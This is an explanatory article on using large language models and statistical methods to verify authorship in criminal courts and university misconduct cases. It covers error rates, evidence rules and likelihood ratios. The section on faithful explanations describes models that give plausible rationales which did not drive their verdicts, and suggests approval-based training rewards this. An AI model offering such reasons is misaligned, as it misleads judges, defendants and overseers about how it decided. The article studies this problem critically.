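# Large language models for authorship verification in courts and universities, and whether their explanations can be trusted

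## What authorship verification is and what makes an explanation faithful

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether two texts, or one text and a set of known writings, have the same author. Police and courts need it when someone disputes who wrote a threatening letter, a will or a confession. Universities need it when an essay reads unlike anything the student has handed in before. Until recently, it relied on a linguist's reading or a statistical comparison of word counts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now compare the texts and give an answer with reasons in ordinary prose. These reasons are much of the attraction, because courts and universities have to justify their findings. But they also call for suspicion, because a model can write convincing reasons that had nothing to do with its answer.

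In August 2004 the Metropolitan Police in London were holding a terrorism suspect, Dhiren Barot, and had forty hours to show that he had written an anonymous document of about thirty pages. Tim Grant, a linguist the police called, classes the case as verification in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022) because it involved one suspect, a small set of known texts (his undisputed writings) and one questioned text (the anonymous document).

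Authorship attribution is the related task of deciding which person wrote a text, with or without a list of candidates. An example is deciding whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote the disputed *Federalist Papers*. AI-text detection is the task of deciding only whether a person or a model wrote a text. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) treats detection as a separate problem. The difference matters in a disciplinary hearing because a detector can correctly classify an essay as human-written even if the student paid a friend to write it.

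Verification is usually harder than attribution, even though it is a yes-or-no question. An analyst with a short list of candidates can pick the closest match, but an analyst with a single suspect has to decide whether the match is close enough. Grant points out that nobody has a principled measure of the distance between two styles, or a well-defined threshold at which two texts count as one person's work. The hardest case is comparing one questioned text with one known text, because the known text has to represent everything its author might write. Verification does have a practical advantage, which Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *When Writing Style Drifts*. A system can handle authors who were not in its training data, so a new suspect does not require a new model.

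### Individual style

Authorship verification assumes that a writer's habits recur from text to text and differ from other writers' habits. Linguists call a person's own version of a language an idiolect. Grant notes that the assumption has a strong and a weak form. An analyst who wants to single out one writer from the whole population needs everyone's idiolect to be distinct, while an analyst with two suspects needs only those two idiolects to differ.

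There is decent evidence that people differ in how they write. *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis* (Nini, 2023) reviews work on the emails of Enron, the collapsed American company. That work found that only one employee used the phrase "please review and let's discuss", ordinary as it is.

A stylistic feature is a measurable habit of this kind, whether in word choice, grammar, punctuation or layout. The most durable features are the rates of function words such as "the", "of" and "and". The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used them on the *Federalist Papers* in the 1960s because the rates depend little on a text's topic. Character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters, have also been very successful. Grant illustrates them with the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, where the eleven characters of "it was the " (including spaces)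 occur three times in lower case. A computer also counts the pair "es", which recurs in the passage but shows nothing about how Dickens built a sentence.

Coulthard's *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness* (2004) did much to establish the idea of idiolect in forensic work, but it calls the linguistic fingerprint an unhelpful, if not misleading, metaphor. Unlike prints of the same finger, samples of a person's writing vary, and none contains everything an examiner needs to identify the writer. Researchers have tried thousands of features, but according to Nini they have found none that stays constant for an author across time and genre.

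Style shifts with the audience, the medium, the occasion and the writer's age. Kiefer and colleagues collected forum posts, reviews and stories by the same people from a German fan-fiction site and plotted each writer's stylistic features in each genre. The points separated mostly by genre, even where one person had written all three. Nini cites findings that even function words respond more strongly to genre than to author. A student's timed exam script and polished term paper should therefore differ somewhat, and a difference between them is weak evidence that someone else wrote one of them.

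### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most verification systems first turn a pair of texts into a number. A classic example is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002. It asks how far each text departs from the average rate of each common word, and then how much the two texts' departures differ:

Δ(A,B) = (1/N) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

N is the number of words compared, and zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which a text's rate of word i is above or below the average. Nini gives an example with two words. Text A has 56 uses of "the" and 32 of "of" in 800 words, or 7 and 4 per cent. Text B has 27 and 90 in 900 words, or 3 and 10 per cent. Suppose the average rate of each word is 2 per cent, with standard deviations of 1 for "the" and 2 for "of". Text A then scores 5 and 1, and Text B scores 1 and 4. The differences are 4 and 3, and Delta is their mean, 3.5. Real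 applications compare hundreds or thousands of words. Delta is a distance, so it is smaller for more similar texts, whereas many other systems report similarity scores, which are larger.

A verification system labels two texts "same author" if their similarity score is above a threshold. Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025), in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, say that the right threshold depends on which error one would rather make. A false positive is a verdict of "same author" on texts by different people, and in court it can tie an innocent person to a threatening letter. A false negative is a verdict of "different authors" on texts by the same person. The labels swap when a university investigates cheating, because the accusation then follows from a verdict of "different authors". If the system fails to match an honest student's essay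 to their earlier work, the error is a false negative in verification but a false positive in the cheating investigation.

Take an invented test of 100 same-author pairs and 100 different-author pairs. At a low threshold the system finds 80 of the true matches and wrongly matches 20 of the others. At a higher one it finds 60 and wrongly matches 5. F1, a score from 0 to 1, combines the share of true matches found with the share of reported matches that are true. It equals twice the correct matches, divided by that same figure plus both kinds of error. The low threshold gives 160/200, or 0.80; the high one gives 120/165, or about 0.73. F1 therefore favours the setting with four times as many false matches, which a defence lawyer would not. (Some studies, including that of Kiefer and colleagues, report macro F1, the average of the F1 for "same" and the F1 for "different".)

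AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen same-author pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-author pair, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Both settings above belong to one system, so they have the same AUC. AUC is therefore nearly useless for estimating how often a particular verdict will be wrong, though it is good for comparing systems.

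Neither measure gives credit for declining to answer. The PAN competitions, the field's regular contests, let a system decline by returning exactly 0.5, and two of their measures give credit for doing so on hard pairs. Forensic scientists often prefer to report a likelihood ratio instead of a yes or no. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the texts share an author than if they do not.

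### Topic leakage

A verifier can earn a good score for the wrong reason. Take two invented texts. Ruth wrote the known one:

> The starter was sluggish, so I fed it rye flour; by the evening it had doubled, and I baked the loaf in a covered pot.

Tom wrote the questioned one:

> My starter's sluggish again. Fed it rye flour, left it overnight, it doubled! Baked the loaf in a covered pot.

A system that compares vocabulary finds the starter, the rye flour, the loaf and the covered pot in both texts and wrongly labels them "same author". The styles are very different. Ruth writes one long sentence joined by a semicolon and gives most of her verbs a subject. Tom drops his subjects, contracts "is" and uses an exclamation mark. Suppose Ruth then writes about her bicycle: "The brake was rubbing, so I loosened the cable; by the afternoon it had settled, and I rode home in the rain." This sentence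 is built like her bread text but shares only grammatical words with it, so the same system labels the two texts "different authors" and is wrong again.

Topic leakage is this error of judging authorship by shared subject matter when the comparison was meant to be about style. Halvani and Graner, in *POSNoise* (2020), warn that features laden with topic can sway a verdict in just this way. (A sentence or two is far too little for a real analysis, of course, though real cases are not generous either. Grant reports that standard methods struggle below 500 words, while the criminal texts that reached Germany's federal police between 2002 and 2005 averaged 248.)

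A high AUC on unfamiliar topics is poor evidence that a verifier has learned style. In *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) built a verifier designed to perform badly. They masked the most frequent words, which are mostly grammatical, and left content words such as "dogs" and "garden". They then tested it on fan fiction about fictional worlds that were absent from its training data, where it should have done poorly. It still reached an AUC of 0.95 to 0.96, against roughly 0.965 for an ordinary comparison of character n-grams. The gap was wider on F1, at 0.83 against 0.92 on the more carefully separated topics. Some of the verifier's success may be legitimate, since people also have habits in their choice of nouns and verbs.

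Sawatphol and colleagues use "topic leakage" more narrowly, to mean an overlap between the topics in training and test data that spoils a test meant to cover unfamiliar topics. The two senses are related because this overlap lets a system pass the test by relying on topic.

### What makes an explanation faithful

Suppose a model compares Ruth's bread text with Tom's and answers "same author". Its rationale, an explanation in ordinary language, is that both texts contain exactly two commas, use "it" more than once, and end with a prepositional phrase. Anyone can check that these claims are correct. But suppose the answer really came from the baking words. If we replace those in Tom's text with words about bicycles and keep the commas, the pronouns and the closing phrase, the model now answers "different authors". The rationale correctly describes features of both texts, but those features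 didn't decide the model's answer.

The rationale is true of the texts. It may well also be plausible, which in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) means that it convinces people. But it is not faithful, because it does not accurately represent how the model reached its verdict. It would still be unfaithful if Ruth had written Tom's text and the verdict had been correct, because the commas would still have played no part in that verdict.

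An explanation can also be faithful but wrong about the text. For example, a model might misread a dash as a semicolon, base its decision on that, and give an explanation that accurately reports this reason. An explanation can also be true and faithful but persuade nobody. Nini describes experiments on Delta which suggest that authors differ in their whole pattern of over-used and under-used words, with no single word mattering much. A faithful explanation of a verdict based on that pattern would be a table of several hundred small deviations. A rationale that picked out three telling habits would be far easier to read, but it would misdescribe how the method reached its verdict.

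Readers cannot detect an unfaithful explanation by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one, so human approval measures only plausibility. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, but would learn nothing from them about how the system works. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who takes it to be the model's actual reasoning. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since all explanations simplify, and would rather ask whether one is faithful enough for a given use.

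Language models may be especially prone to giving explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that training on human approval rewards explanations people like, whether or not they are accurate. Measuring faithfulness also remains an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests whose conclusions vary between tasks and models.

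The word "faithful" can mislead buyers of such systems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) observes that work on AI fabrications often calls an output "faithful" when it sticks to the user's input, and the rationale about commas meets that standard.

Zeng and colleagues add a further requirement, traceability. A feature is traceable if anyone can recompute its value from the text and get the same result. A count of two commas is traceable, but "formality" is not, because reasonable readers can disagree about how formal the same page is. If a rationale cites a shared "warm, conversational tone", readers therefore can't make even the simplest check, which is whether the description is true of the texts. But an explanation can use traceable features and still be unfaithful, as the comma example shows. The system that Zeng and colleagues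 built has the same problem in practice. It adds a neural network's correction to a score computed from traceable features, and the correction sometimes reverses the verdict those features gave.

### Four ways to use a language model

The simplest way to verify authorship with a language model is to give a general model both texts, ask whether one person wrote them, and request reasons. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on many pairs of texts with known answers. Kiefer and colleagues did this with Google's open model Gemma, which then answered only yes or no. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to write a rationale if the training examples include rationales.

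A third way uses the model's probabilities instead of the text it writes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so an analyst can measure how predictable the questioned text becomes once the model has been given the known texts. An older, related method uses a compression program instead of a language model, and it had the highest AUC of any method in tests by Sawatphol and colleagues, about 0.98. Finally, a model can convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the verdict depends on the distance between the two lists.

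Methods based on probabilities or embeddings produce only a score. Prompted models and models trained to explain their verdicts can give reasons in ordinary language, but researchers disagree about the value of these reasons. Huang and colleagues consider them more transparent than hidden embeddings. Zeng and colleagues hold that a language model's explanation does not represent the reasoning behind its prediction at all. That claim is too sweeping if faithfulness comes in degrees, but the claim of transparency needs evidence that the model reached its verdict for the reasons it gave, and a readable explanation is not enough to show this.

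## What courts require of authorship evidence

When an expert tells a jury that the defendant wrote a ransom note, the court shouldn't rely on that opinion unless the defence has had a fair chance to show that it is wrong. The defence needs to know how the method works, how often it errs on similar texts, and whether the expert applied it properly to this note. A method that does well on business emails may do badly on text messages, and even a good method will mislead if the defendant's wife wrote half of the texts used as samples of the defendant's writing. If the expert can't disclose this information, the defence can only ask the jury to distrust a confident expert.

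### Daubert and Rule 702

In American federal courts, the judge examines expert evidence before the jury hears it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, lists the factors that judges take from it: whether the technique is testable, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it. Judges use these factors as a guide and don't have to apply all of them. *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to every kind of expert, so it covers linguists even if their work isn't considered science. Some state courts, including New York's, use an older test based mainly on whether the field accepts the method.

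The error rate is probably the hardest factor for authorship work to satisfy. An analyst can run a method on pairs of texts with known answers and count the mistakes, but the result holds only for texts of similar length and genre. An accuracy of 90 per cent on novels means little in a case about six text messages. Standards matter because an analyst with no fixed rule about which features to count can read both texts first and then pick the features that match.

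Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has explicitly required the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury, as if they affected only how much weight the testimony deserved. The last requirement also bars experts from claiming more than their methods support. For example, an analyst whose method is wrong one time in ten can't reliably conclude from it that the defendant certainly wrote a note.

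### Rule 707 and opinions without an expert

Rule 702 covers testimony by expert witnesses, but a police officer could instead paste a threatening letter and a suspect's emails into a chatbot and tell the jury what it answered. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no American evidence rule squarely prevents such testimony. A judge could still exclude it, for example as unfairly prejudicial, but the officer doesn't have to show that the chatbot performs the task well.

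Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert, but it is not in force. According to the timeline in Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's guide, the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and public comment closed in February 2026. On 7 May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule but declined to send it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from an advocacy group. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes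 officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

The May redraft is still the best guide to what the committee thinks a court should ask. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the evidence would have to give the opposing party reasonable notice. Furman reports that the accompanying draft note directs judges to consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to it.

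### Britain and the European Union

England and Wales regulate forensic work partly through the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code, which took effect on 2 October 2023 and was replaced by a second version on 2 October 2025. The code requires practitioners to validate their methods and declare whether they comply. A breach doesn't automatically exclude the evidence, but a court may take it into account. The code applies only to the forensic activities it lists, so an authorship analyst has to check whether a particular job is covered. In 2021 guidance, the regulator also endorsed the likelihood ratio as a way to express the strength of evidence. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) cites that guidance in support of its own work. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So,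 2026) reports an instruction that follows a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI tools before they reach a courtroom. Its high-risk category includes systems that help law enforcement evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases, and systems that help judges interpret facts and law. Providers must document how these systems work, build in automatic logs, state their accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

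It is arguable whether an authorship verifier belongs on that list. A tool that checks whether a suspect composed a confession clearly evaluates evidence, but one that links a suspect to an anonymous letter looks more like a source of new evidence. The entry also covers only systems used by or for law enforcement, so it probably wouldn't cover the same software when a defence expert uses it.

### Authorship analysis in court

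In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), the American ruling most directly on this point, prosecutors asked a federal court in New Jersey to let an FBI agent, James Fitzgerald, compare disputed writings with the defendant's and say who wrote them. The judge let Fitzgerald describe the similarities but excluded any opinion on authorship, because the technique had no known error rate, no recognised standard and no meaningful peer review. This compromise is less cautious than it looks, because a jury that hears an FBI agent list striking similarities can guess the conclusion without knowing how often two strangers share that many habits.

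Fitzgerald had earlier worked on the case of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber". Newspapers published Kaczynski's manifesto in 1995, and the FBI used similarities between it and his other writings to obtain a search warrant for his cabin. A defence linguist objected that the shared words and phrases were common. Mikros cites twelve of them, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably". According to Coulthard's 2004 paper, the FBI responded by searching the internet for documents containing all twelve, and found 69, all of them copies of the manifesto.

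That is impressive, but the analysts had chosen the twelve items because both sets of writings contained them. A fairer test would take many pairs of texts by different people, pick out the items each pair shared, and count how often a pair shared twelve items that no other document contained together. The court upheld the warrant, which requires only probable cause. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998, so no trial jury weighed the comparison.

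English courts have had a worse experience with the cusum technique, which the Scottish scholar Andrew Morton promoted and nobody had properly tested. An analyst charts sentence length alongside a habit such as the use of very short words. If the two lines separate, a second author has supposedly contributed. Thomas McCrossen's lawyers relied on the technique at the Court of Appeal in London in 1991. Independent studies over the next few years found that it could not reliably tell writers apart.

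Linguists have had more success with messages from murder victims' phones and email accounts. In 2008, an English jury convicted David Hodgson of murdering Jenny Nicholl after Malcolm Coulthard gave evidence about texts sent from her phone. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes a similar deception by Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. Starbuck had noticed that Debbie often used semicolons and copied the habit, but the linguists on the case saw that the two used them for different grammatical purposes. An opponent can challenge this evidence, since anyone can classify the semicolons again. Such cases are easier than most because the analyst usually has only two plausible writers to distinguish.

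No court is known to have ruled on an authorship opinion from a large language model. In testimony for a January hearing, one witness reported searching the case law and finding no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions as evidence without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). That search is almost a year old, and it did not cover experts who use such systems.

The nearest precedent is *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case in which an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a calculation of damages but couldn't remember the prompts. The judge entered the same question into Copilot on three court computers and got three different answers, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence, and that a court should hold a hearing on its reliability before admitting it. Those answers differed by only about $3,000, whereas an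 error in a yes-or-no verdict on authorship reverses the conclusion.

Lawyers are already using AI-text detectors, which assess whether AI wrote a text, a different question from whether a particular person wrote it. *Defense by ChatGPT* (Cole, 2026) reports that in November the US Justice Department cited results from the detector Pangram in a voter fraud case to argue that opposing counsel had used AI to write motions.

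### The likelihood ratio

Judges in *Van Wyk*'s position have to choose between a bare list of similarities and a flat statement that the defendant is the author. The likelihood ratio offers something in between. It compares how probable the evidence would be under two competing hypotheses:

LR = P(E | Hₚ) / P(E | H_d)

E is the evidence the analyst observes in the questioned and known texts. Hₚ is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect wrote the questioned text, and H_d is the defence's hypothesis that someone else did. A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution's hypothesis, a ratio below 1 supports the defence's, and a ratio of 1 supports neither.

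The ratio does not give the probability that the suspect is the author. To get that, the court has to combine it with everything else it knows:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

Suppose 1,001 people had access to an account used to send a threat, and nothing else singles out the suspect. The prior odds that the suspect wrote it are 1 to 1,000. If a linguist then reports a likelihood ratio of 100, the posterior odds are 1/1,000 × 100, or 1 to 10, which is a probability of 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

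If a suspect always writes in a certain pattern and 1 in 100 other people do too, about ten of the 1,000 others with access write that way, so the suspect is one of eleven candidates. A juror who hears that the pattern is "a hundred times more probable" if the suspect wrote the text, and concludes that the suspect is 99 per cent certain to be guilty, has made a serious mistake. The 99 per cent figure would be right for authorship, though not necessarily for guilt, if the prior odds had been even, as they might be when only two people could have sent a message.

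The main reason for experts to report the likelihood ratio and leave the verdict to the court is that a linguist doesn't know what the phone records or the witnesses have shown, and shouldn't guess. If the linguist takes the phone records into account, the jury may count them twice. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, add that experts legally must not comment on the posterior odds. That is too broad for American federal courts, where Rule 704 generally lets an expert give an opinion on an ultimate issue, but the logical objection to experts giving posterior odds applies in every court.

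An opponent can also attack the choice of H_d, the hypothesis that someone else wrote the text. "Someone else" might mean any adult who writes English or another engineer in the same office. If all the engineers write "as per my last email", the phrase doesn't help distinguish between them, even though it is rare among English-writing adults in general. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on which texts the expert uses to represent the alternative authors.

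### Calibration

A program may report a number as a likelihood ratio even though it is not calibrated as one. Barlow and colleagues explain calibration using weather forecasts. Forecasts of a 70 per cent chance of rain are well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days they cover, but they overstate the chance if it rains on only 60 per cent. Similarly, a verifier's ratio of 100 is calibrated if ratios of that size occur 100 times as often for same-author pairs as for different-author pairs. A verifier can rank pairs well enough to have an excellent AUC and still produce poorly calibrated ratios that mislead the jury.

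The usual remedy is logistic regression. The analyst runs the verifier on many pairs with known answers and fits a straight line that converts each raw score x into a calibrated logarithm of the ratio:

log LR = α + βx

In an invented case with base-10 logarithms, a raw score of 10, read literally, would mean a ratio of ten billion. If the known pairs give α = −0.5 and β = 0.25, the calibrated value is −0.5 + 0.25 × 10 = 2, and the ratio is 100.

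The expert then has to check the result on further known pairs. The standard measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which penalises a system according to how badly each ratio misleads:

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

A ratio of 100 receives a penalty of only about 0.01 if the same person wrote both texts, but about 6.7 if different people did. The measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which seems right for evidence that could send someone to prison. Lower scores are better, and a useless system that always reports a ratio of 1 scores exactly 1.

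The other side can challenge calibration on many points because it depends on the expert's choices. The known pairs should resemble the case, but nobody has settled how closely, and suitable texts can be hard to find. Few people have a large collection of genuine threatening letters, for example. Barlow and colleagues point out that the ratios can also differ systematically depending on how the expert makes the different-author pairs. The expert can pair the disputed text with other people's writing, pair the suspect's writing with other people's, or leave out both the disputed text and the suspect's writing.

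Two proposed corrections would remove the need for a separate calibration model. In tests on 15 collections of texts, the better one beat logistic regression about 45 per cent of the time, so it is roughly as good and needs less data. An expert using it would still need reference texts and would have to show that the method works on material like that in the case.

### LambdaG, a verifier built for this framework

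Nini and colleagues designed LambdaG to produce a score that an analyst can turn into a likelihood ratio and trace back to individual words. Its language model is a table of how often words follow one another, not a neural network like those behind chatbots.

The program first hides the topic but preserves the sentence structure. It keeps grammatical words and punctuation and replaces most other words with their part of speech. Ruth's sentence "The starter was sluggish, so I fed it rye flour" becomes roughly "The NOUN was ADJECTIVE, so I VERB it NOUN NOUN".

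The program then builds a "grammar model" from the suspect's known texts. The model estimates the probability of each word or label from up to nine that precede it in the sentence. If a sequence doesn't appear in those texts, the model uses shorter ones, so no word or label gets a probability of zero. To represent how other people write, the program builds a second model from sentences drawn at random from a reference collection, as many as the suspect's texts contain. It repeats the draw 100 times.

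Next it goes through the questioned text one word or label at a time and compares the probabilities:

λ(t) = (1/100) × Σ log [P(t | context; suspect's model) / P(t | context; reference model j)]

Here t is the word or label, and the sum runs over the 100 reference models. In a simplified example with one reference model and base-10 logarithms, the suspect's model gives "so" after a comma a probability of 0.20, and the reference model gives it 0.05. The word is four times as probable under the suspect's model, so it contributes about +0.6. The next word has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04, so it contributes about −0.3. The total is about +0.3, a ratio of 2. LambdaG adds up these contributions over the whole text, and logistic regression calibrates the sum.

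Nini and colleagues tested it on twelve collections of English texts, each with equal numbers of same-author and different-author cases. The table covers five of these collections.

| Texts | Correct verdicts | Different-author cases wrongly called "same author" | Cllr after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 96% | 7 of 156 | 0.25 |
| Enron emails | 91% | 3 of 48 | 0.43 |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 26 of 140 | 0.89 |
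| Hotel and restaurant reviews | 77% | 61 of 240 | 0.73 |
| News articles | 71% | 322 of 1,331 | 0.81 |

Compared with seven established methods, LambdaG had the highest accuracy on seven of the twelve collections and the second highest on four. LUAR, a neural network that compares embeddings, came closest to it on several. LUAR was much more accurate on news (81 per cent) when the content words were left in the text, though it may have been relying on topic. On forum posts chosen so that topic would mislead a verifier, LUAR's accuracy fell to 61 per cent, while LambdaG's was 87 per cent. A simpler classifier based on differences in stylistic features reached 94 per cent on the same posts.

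Two of these results would matter a lot to a defence lawyer. LambdaG classed almost a quarter of the different-author news cases as "same author", so its good average would not help someone accused of writing a news article. It gave the right verdict on 78 per cent of the scientific papers, yet its likelihood ratios for them were barely more informative than no evidence at all. This was partly because the line that the researchers fitted to their training cases did not suit the test cases well. The Cllr was 0.89, and would have been 0.64 with ideal calibration. The researchers had plenty of papers to fit the line on, and an expert in a real case will usually have fewer.

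Because the raw score is a plain sum, the program can show an examiner how much each part of the questioned text contributed, ranking the sentences and colouring the words. The habits that stand out are often ordinary, such as "enough to be" followed by an adverb and a verb. A defence expert with the same texts, reference collection, code and random draws can reproduce every number, and can also swap in another reference collection to see how much the ratio changes.

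The coloured text faithfully explains the raw score, because the colours represent the quantities that the program added up. It can still mislead if a prosecutor shows the jury only the three reddest phrases. Nini and colleagues also interpret the red phrases as unconscious routines in the author's memory. They concede that nobody can know this for certain, and a court can accept the calculation without accepting this interpretation.

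### What a prompted model's rationale could satisfy

A general model that reads both texts and writes out its reasons could meet some of these requirements. An examiner could fix the prompt, run it on several hundred pairs of texts like those in the case, and publish the error rate. The examiner could also ask for a numerical score for each pair and calibrate the scores by logistic regression, as with LambdaG. Calibration is essential because a figure such as "90 per cent likely" in the model's output is a probability of authorship and can't replace a likelihood ratio. It includes prior odds that nobody in the case has chosen or can examine.

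None of this testing would show that the rationale is faithful. This is a problem under Rule 702, which requires the method to be reliably applied to the facts, because a rationale reads like a description of that application. The defence can check whether semicolons cited in a rationale appear in both texts, but it has no reference collection or count with which to challenge a claim that they are "distinctive". Cross-examination won't help much either, because the model's answer to a lawyer's question would be newly generated text, which may be no more faithful than the original rationale.

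The draft note to Rule 707 takes a sensible approach. Furman reports that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its reliability has not been established. The party offering the result could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by producing validation studies with a low error rate. A prompted model's output might therefore be admissible without any rationale. A party with good validation studies would do better to rely on them than to present the rationale as the model's reasoning. The danger is that a party without such studies could use a fluent rationale to persuade a judge that the system can be explained.

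The draft note also tells judges to ask whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. This is difficult with a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers. The output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different reasons and occasionally a different verdict. The provider may also update the model without changing its name, so an error rate measured in March may not apply to the version used on the ransom note in June. The provider may also withdraw the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, less than two years after releasing it, and a criminal appeal can easily come after the model used in the case has been withdrawn.

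Saved prompts and replies show what the model wrote about the texts it compared, but the defence can't use them to find out what it would have written if the examiner had supplied known texts by the suspect's brother instead. An examiner can avoid this problem by using a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that define it) and giving the other side a copy, together with the software and settings. An examiner who insists on a model hosted by a provider should at least use a dated version, repeat each comparison many times and report how often the verdict changed. The defence also needs time to run its own tests before the provider retires that version, because nobody can check the error rate afterwards.

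## Checking whether students wrote their own essays

A university that doubts a student wrote an essay has an advantage over a court because it usually holds other work by the same student. But it has far more cases and less money for each, and it rarely has an expert. It usually suspects contract cheating, in which a student hands in work written by someone else, such as a company that sells essays (an "essay mill"), a tutor, a friend or a parent. Quesnel and Stoesz (2025), in *How well do students know their writing?*, add that undeclared and unauthorised use of a chatbot may also count.

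Nobody knows how common contract cheating is. According to Quesnel and Stoesz, about 2 to 4 per cent of students admit to it in ordinary surveys, but methods that reward honesty and correct for underreporting suggest 8 to 11.5 per cent. *Accused* (2023), a study of students suspected of using ChatGPT, cites a review that found an average of 3.52 per cent in surveys since 1978 and 15.7 per cent in those since 2014. The share of essays that are bought is presumably lower than these shares of students, since few students who cheat buy everything they submit.

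Plagiarism software looks for passages that match web pages, publications or other students' work. It misses bought essays because somebody wrote each one for a single customer. Markers often miss them too. *Detection of Online Contract Cheating Through Stylometry* (Ison, 2020) describes a British study in which ten markers graded two bought essays and none noticed a problem, though nobody had told them to look for one. In *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018), experienced markers who knew what to look for caught 58 per cent of bought assignments. Ison's figures for that experiment imply that this rose to 82 per cent after a workshop, while the share of genuine assignments the markers wrongly suspected fell from about 17 per cent to 13 per cent.

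### Comparing an essay with earlier work

The alternative is to check whether the essay reads like the student's previous ones. Stavngaard, Sørensen and colleagues built a system to do this in *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (2019), using essays from MaCom, whose data cover 90 per cent of Danish high schools. They removed names and the first 200 characters of each essay, because some essays contained text that identified the writer. They also dropped very short texts and students with fewer than five essays. That left 131,095 essays by 10,095 students, or about 13 each.

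They then trained a neural network on pairs of essays labelled by whether they shared an author. The network searches each essay's characters for 1,200 learned patterns, each four or eight characters long. It records the strongest match for each pattern, and these values form the essay's embedding. It then converts the difference between two essays' embeddings into a similarity score between 0 and 1.

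To check a new essay, the system scores it against each of the student's earlier essays and combines the scores, giving less weight to older work:

weight = e^(−0.1 × age in months)

An essay from this month has a weight of 1, and a year-old essay has a weight of about 0.30. Suppose a new essay scores 0.5 against the recent one and 0.9 against the old one. The weighted average is (0.5 + 0.30 × 0.9) / 1.30, or about 0.59. The system flags anything below 0.57, so this essay just passes.

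Stavngaard and colleagues tested the system on 3,688 students whose work it had never seen. For each student, it checked the latest essay and a random essay by somebody else. The system was right 87.5 per cent of the time, with an AUC of 0.947, and it caught 89.6 per cent of the essays by somebody else. A version of Burrows's Delta, the older word-counting method, was right 67.7 per cent of the time.

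Their "false accusation rate" of 14.1 per cent is the share of accusations that were wrong in a test where half the essays were swapped. The share of honest essays that the system flagged works out at about 14.7 per cent, or one in seven. The two figures are close here only because of the even split between honest and swapped essays.

The researchers had no essays that they knew were ghostwritten. The swapped essays came from other pupils, and a professional trying to sound like a pupil may be easier or harder to catch. Some of the essays treated as honest were probably ghostwritten. Stavngaard and colleagues conclude that schools should use the system only to alert the teacher, who should always have the final say.

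### Other studies of student writing

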